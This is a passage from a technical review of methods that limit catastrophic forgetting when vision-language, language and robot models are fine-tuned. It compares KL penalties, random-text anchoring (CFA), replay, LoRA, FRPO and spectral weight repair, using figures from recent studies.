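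A penalty also can't supply missing knowledge. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, argue that GRPO with a KL penalty preserves general abilities but fails in specialised fields where the model hardly ever produces a good answer. To fix this, they show the model the beginning of the reference answer and ask for the rest, shrinking the part shown from the whole answer to nothing as training proceeds. They report results close to those of SFT on medical images and geometry, with much better retention of general abilities.

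### Penalties on random text

Kumar and colleagues, who found the large losses hidden by average scores, changed the inputs on which they compare the two models. Their method, Content-Free Anchoring (CFA), uses sequences of random tokens. Before training, the original model reads 1,280 of these sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, and the program stores a summary of its predictions at every position. During reward training, the program penalises the new model for predicting something different:

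$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{\lambda}{d}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[w_s\,\Big\|\sum_v \big(\pi_\theta(v|s)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(v|s)\big)\,e_v\Big\|^2\right]$$

Here e_v is the embedding of token v, the list of d numbers that represents it inside the model. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so moving probability from one word to a near-synonym incurs only a small penalty, whereas KL treats all distinct tokens as equally different. The weight w_s is largest where the original model split most of its probability among a few plausible tokens.

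The table shows the change on whichever of ten outside tests suffered most after an 8B model learned a single task.

| Penalty during reward training | Route finding | Medical textbooks | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA, random text | −3.1% | −1.8% | −4.4% |
| The same penalty on real images and text | −12.1% | −3.5% | −7.1% |
| KL on the task's own prompts | −14.2% | −7.6% | −9.6% |

Ordinary KL did fairly well at this size but was unreliable with other models. After medical training, the worst loss with KL was 36.0% in the 2B model and 52.7% in Gemma 4 E2B, a model from another family. CFA's worst loss across all VLMs in the study was 9.1%.

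Meaningless text can protect a model's ability to count objects in a photograph if the model's predictions on that text respond to the same weight changes as the ability does. In the earlier example with two weights, u and v, the log-odds of a right answer about the photograph were 2 − u. Suppose the log-odds of some next token in the random text are 0.5u. A penalty that keeps this value within 0.1 of where it began keeps u within 0.2, so accuracy on photographs can fall only from 88% to 86%. If no prediction in the random text depends on u, the penalty does not limit u at all. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for small changes.

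Real examples best protect the abilities they cover. On six further tests, the version with real data kept its ability to read text in images, which its examples covered, but lost 29.9% on its worst test, compared with 7.4% for CFA. However, random text never passes through the part of the model that processes images, so the penalty doesn't directly limit changes there. According to the theory, protecting an ability that conflicts with the new task itself requires relevant examples.

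CFA interfered little with new learning. On medical questions, it matched the unprotected method in one model (78.0% against 77.9%) and beat it in another (77.0% against 68.7%). Each training step took about 11% longer with CFA. Most of these results come from single runs.

### Replaying old material

InstructGPT, a 2022 language model from OpenAI, combined PPO with continued training on ordinary pretraining text:

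$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \gamma L_{\text{text}}$$

This method has the same form as PPO with behaviour cloning, but the model copies broad text instead of task demonstrations. According to Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, it was meant to reduce drift more than a KL penalty alone could.

Phan and colleagues applied replay to VLMs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on reasoning questions and mixed in examples of finding objects and reading text in images. The table shows three of their nine tests. LISA measures how well a model marks out a described object, OCRBench v2 tests reading, and MathVision tests mathematics.

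| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 9.5 |
| Reasoning questions only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 24.9 |
| With replay | 65.2 | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| With replay and a KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 18.4 |
| With replay and changing weights | 67.2 | 39.7 | 25.1 |

Replay prevented the loss on LISA but lowered the mathematics score by almost three points. Adding a KL penalty recovered 1.5 points in reading but lowered mathematics by another 3.7.

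The last row uses Phan and colleagues' own method, which gives more weight to objectives that are still improving or fluctuating. It did best on all three tests, although it's hard to see how the weights alone could explain this. Late in training, the priority scores they describe are about 1.0 for the format reward and 1.3 for the accuracy reward, so their settings give accuracy only about 6% more weight. The weights can differ more early in training, when some objectives improve much faster than others.

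The replayed examples also closely resembled two of the tests, so some of the retention may come from practice on those examples. These results show that replay can protect abilities a developer has anticipated, but they are weaker evidence that it protects others.

A small amount of old data can be enough to preserve a robot model's earlier skills. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports on two VLAs trained by imitation on one task after another. Without old data, their success on earlier tasks in a set of object-moving tasks fell by an average of 70 and 75 percentage points as they learned later ones. When the researchers kept a fifth of each old task's data and mixed it into later training, the average change was less than one point. With only 2% of the data, the VLAs lost roughly 10 to 20 points across several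 sets of tasks, compared with 40 to 50 for small networks trained from scratch. A few steps of retraining restored skills that the VLAs seemed to have lost, which indicates that much of the underlying knowledge had survived.

### Replaying the model's own outputs

Few developers of open models publish their pretraining data, so most people who adapt those models cannot use InstructGPT's approach. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked with text-only models and replaced the pretraining data with text sampled from the original model. During later SFT, they penalised the new model for changing its predictions on that text.

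The method works even with a model trained to chat. When given only the marker that begins a text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote openings of research articles, stories and computer programs that resembled its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues then trained it on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A KL penalty on the generated text almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

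The effect of replay also depends on how the model is trained on the replayed text. When Marek and colleagues substituted another model's pretraining data and trained on it in the ordinary way, forgetting was worse than with no replay, because the model was learning a second new body of text. A KL penalty on the same data worked well because it only discouraged changes to the model's existing predictions.

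Replay can't add capacity to a model that is already full. Marek and colleagues trained two small models mainly on English and then taught both Spanish. The model that had seen 20 tokens of text per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The other had seen 17,000 tokens per weight, and it gained in Spanish only by losing English, however strong the penalty was. It had only six million weights, which could store about 1.5 to 3 megabytes at an estimated two to four bits each. Larger models trained on less text had more capacity left to learn.

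When the model had spare capacity, replay also made training faster by allowing a higher learning rate, which would normally increase forgetting. The study did not include images or reward training. Most VLMs can't generate photographs to replay, but CFA's results suggest that text alone may protect some visual abilities.

### Limiting how the weights change

LoRA stores all new learning in small added matrices. Whether that prevents forgetting depends on what else is in the training recipe.

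The most encouraging results come from robotics. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train vision-language-action models (VLAs) on one simulated task after another, with no replay and no KL penalty. They trained the main model, the seven-billion-weight OpenVLA-OFT, with rank-32 LoRA. It learned five tasks in each of three sets, with tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate from different starting places, and earned a reward only for success. They measured forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate, in percentage points, between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence. A negative value means that later training improved performance on earlier tasks on average.

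| Set of tasks | Trained tasks, before and after | Forgetting | Untrained tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different positions | 56.9% → 81.2% | 0.3 | 51.5% → 57.1% |
| Different objects | 55.6% → 93.2% | 1.0 | 19.6% → 25.4% |
| Longer tasks | 83.0% → 89.8% | −2.4 | 83.4% → 86.6% |

Forgetting also stayed below two points when the researchers changed the camera, the lighting, the order of the tasks or the robot model. Methods designed to prevent forgetting brought little benefit. One of them, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to weights that seem important to old tasks. With EWC, the final success rate on the first set was 66.1%.

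Hu and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time on that set:

| Version | Trained tasks | Forgetting | Untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Imitation instead of rewards | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| Small network instead of a large VLA | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| All weights instead of LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |

They conclude that the large pretrained model, LoRA and on-policy rewards are all necessary. The small network's forgetting score understates its decline because the score leaves out skill lost on a task before training on that task begins. The network started with 66.8% success and had lost most of its skill at later tasks before it trained on them.

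The learning rate could also explain the damage seen without LoRA. Hu and colleagues kept it at 0.00002 when they trained all the weights. At that same rate, the web agent described earlier stopped giving valid commands and fell to 0% success. The robot's weights also moved about ten times as far without LoRA, by one measure of their overall change. A lower rate might have prevented much of the damage, since training all of a model's weights did little measured harm in the *Super Mario Land* study.

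Hu and colleagues suggest that LoRA limited the robot's forgetting by spreading changes more evenly across the model's layers, whereas full training altered a few layers far more than the others. LoRA's low rank doesn't seem to explain the result, because at rank 512 the changes were almost as complex on average as in full training, yet forgetting was only 0.6 points.

The untrained tasks were also very similar to the trained ones, so success on them doesn't show whether the VLA could still answer questions about photographs.

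### When LoRA is not enough

In Hu and colleagues' comparison, a large LoRA model trained by imitation forgot almost everything. Other studies also found LoRA alone unreliable. In a text-only model with 205 million weights, Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, studied Janus-Pro-7B, which can generate images and answer questions about them. A single LoRA run left its general text ability roughly unchanged. Over three consecutive runs, the model lost what it had learned one run earlier, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by a factor of ten to a hundred or more. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth didn't help. Each run constrained only the kind of output it was training. When the researchers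 also kept the other kind of output close to the original model's, the damage to untrained abilities disappeared without reducing new learning.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, found less forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in text encoders, which represent text but don't write it. LoRA can reduce forgetting without preventing it, so *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty for moving LoRA weights in directions that matter to old abilities.

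Choosing which weights to protect is difficult. In *AWARe*, Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026) identify important weights by their activity and freeze them, and they report better retention in multimodal models. But which weights are important can change during training. After Kumar and colleagues trained a 4B model on medical questions with EWC, its document-reading score fell from 64.4 to 3.8. EWC measures importance once, at the starting weights, and their analysis found that within about 120 steps the weights had moved too far for this measurement to be accurate. With CPO, which chooses the weights to protect by how far they have moved, an 8B model's score on one test outside the training task fell by 65% after medical training. Luo and colleagues designed CPO for a sequence of tasks, so Kumar and colleagues had to adapt it to a single one.

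### Preparing a model for later training

A company that releases a model can't control how others fine-tune it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to make a text-only model's behaviour survive whatever training comes later. Their method, FRPO, looks for a policy π that would still earn a high reward after the worst change Q within a given KL distance ρ:

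$$\max_\pi\ \min_{Q:\ \text{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[r]$$

Solving the inner problem and fixing its strength parameter λ turns this into a formula that training can use:

$$\max_\pi\ -\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 on 80% of its replies and 0 on the rest. Their average rewards are equal, so GRPO favours neither. With λ = 0.2, FRPO scores the consistent model at 0.80 and the other at 0.32. The inconsistent model already produces bad replies, and later training could easily make them more common.

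Sabbaghi and colleagues trained versions of a 7B model on mathematics with GRPO or FRPO, and both reached 73% on a standard test. They then fine-tuned each on programming with SFT. The GRPO version's mathematics score fell to 42.3% and the best FRPO version's to 64.5%, while their programming scores were almost identical (62.5% and 62.4%). Models trained with FRPO also kept more of their tendency to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions or school mathematics.

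The method protects only behaviour that its reward measures. It also assumes that later training stays within a limited distance. The best value of λ was 0.2 for safety and 2 for mathematics, where rewards varied much more.

### Repairing a model afterwards

If a model has already lost abilities, a developer who still has the original weights can try to undo part of the change. The simplest method is to average the old and new weights, which reduces the damage but also weakens the new skill.

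In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) try to separate the new skill from the noise left by training. For each weight matrix, they calculate the change from the original and use singular value decomposition to split it into simple patterns of different strengths. They keep the strong patterns, on the theory that these carry the new skill, and remove the weak ones as noise. For a square matrix, the cut-off is 2.858 times the median strength. If the median is 2, they keep patterns with strengths of 10 and 6 and remove everything below about 5.7. The repair needs no data or further training.

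They tested the new method on two text-only models, each trained with SFT on seven separate tasks. One model's score on school mathematics fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after medical training, and the method recovered 88% of that loss. It recovered an average of 81% of the losses across all the damaged tests, kept 73% of incidental gains on other tests and retained 97% of the score on the target task. Averaging the weights instead recovered 76% of the losses and kept 56% of the gains, but on Llama, one of the two models, it did better than the new method in four of seven cases and tied in two.

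The repair often restored refusals of harmful requests, but it lowered the refusal rate of one Qwen model, which refused 95.0% of them originally, 99.5% after medical fine-tuning and 91.5% after the repair. The method can also fail if a useful skill is spread over many weak patterns. Abro and Tahir didn't test it on reward-trained models, whose weight changes may differ.

*HyperRepair* (2026), also for language models, adds a separate correction without changing the fine-tuned weights, so developers can switch the correction off and recover the fine-tuned model's exact predictions.

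### What these methods leave uncorrected

None of these methods corrects a faulty reward or biased demonstrations. In the refusal experiments, a bad reward damaged the model despite both LoRA and a KL penalty. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping a model close to a reference model does not remove the reference model's faults.

Some methods could make a fault harder to remove. FRPO makes high-reward behaviour survive later training, so if the reward is flawed, the bad behaviour it favours would survive too. Spectral repair keeps the strongest changes, which may include an unwanted habit that the reward or the demonstrations heavily reinforced. Showing a model part of a reference answer passes on any error in that part. Developers still have to fix the reward and the demonstrations separately, whichever method in the table they use.

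| Method | Failure it addresses | What it needs | Cost in new learning | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on task prompts | General drift, including loss of skills needed later in the task | Original model | Can be substantial | Game agent, VLMs |
| Penalty on random text (CFA) | Loss of abilities nobody listed in advance | Original model | Little | VLMs, some text-only models |
| Replay of old data | Loss of known abilities | Old or similar examples | Small to moderate | VLMs, VLAs |
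| Replay of the model's own text | Forgetting when old data are unavailable | Original model with spare capacity | Little, unless the model is full | Text-only models |
| LoRA with on-policy rewards | Forgetting across related robot tasks | Large pretrained model | Little | VLAs |
| FRPO | Loss of a behaviour during later fine-tuning | A reward for that behaviour | Little | Text-only models |
| Spectral repair | Damage that has already happened | Original and fine-tuned weights | About 3% of the target score | Text-only models |
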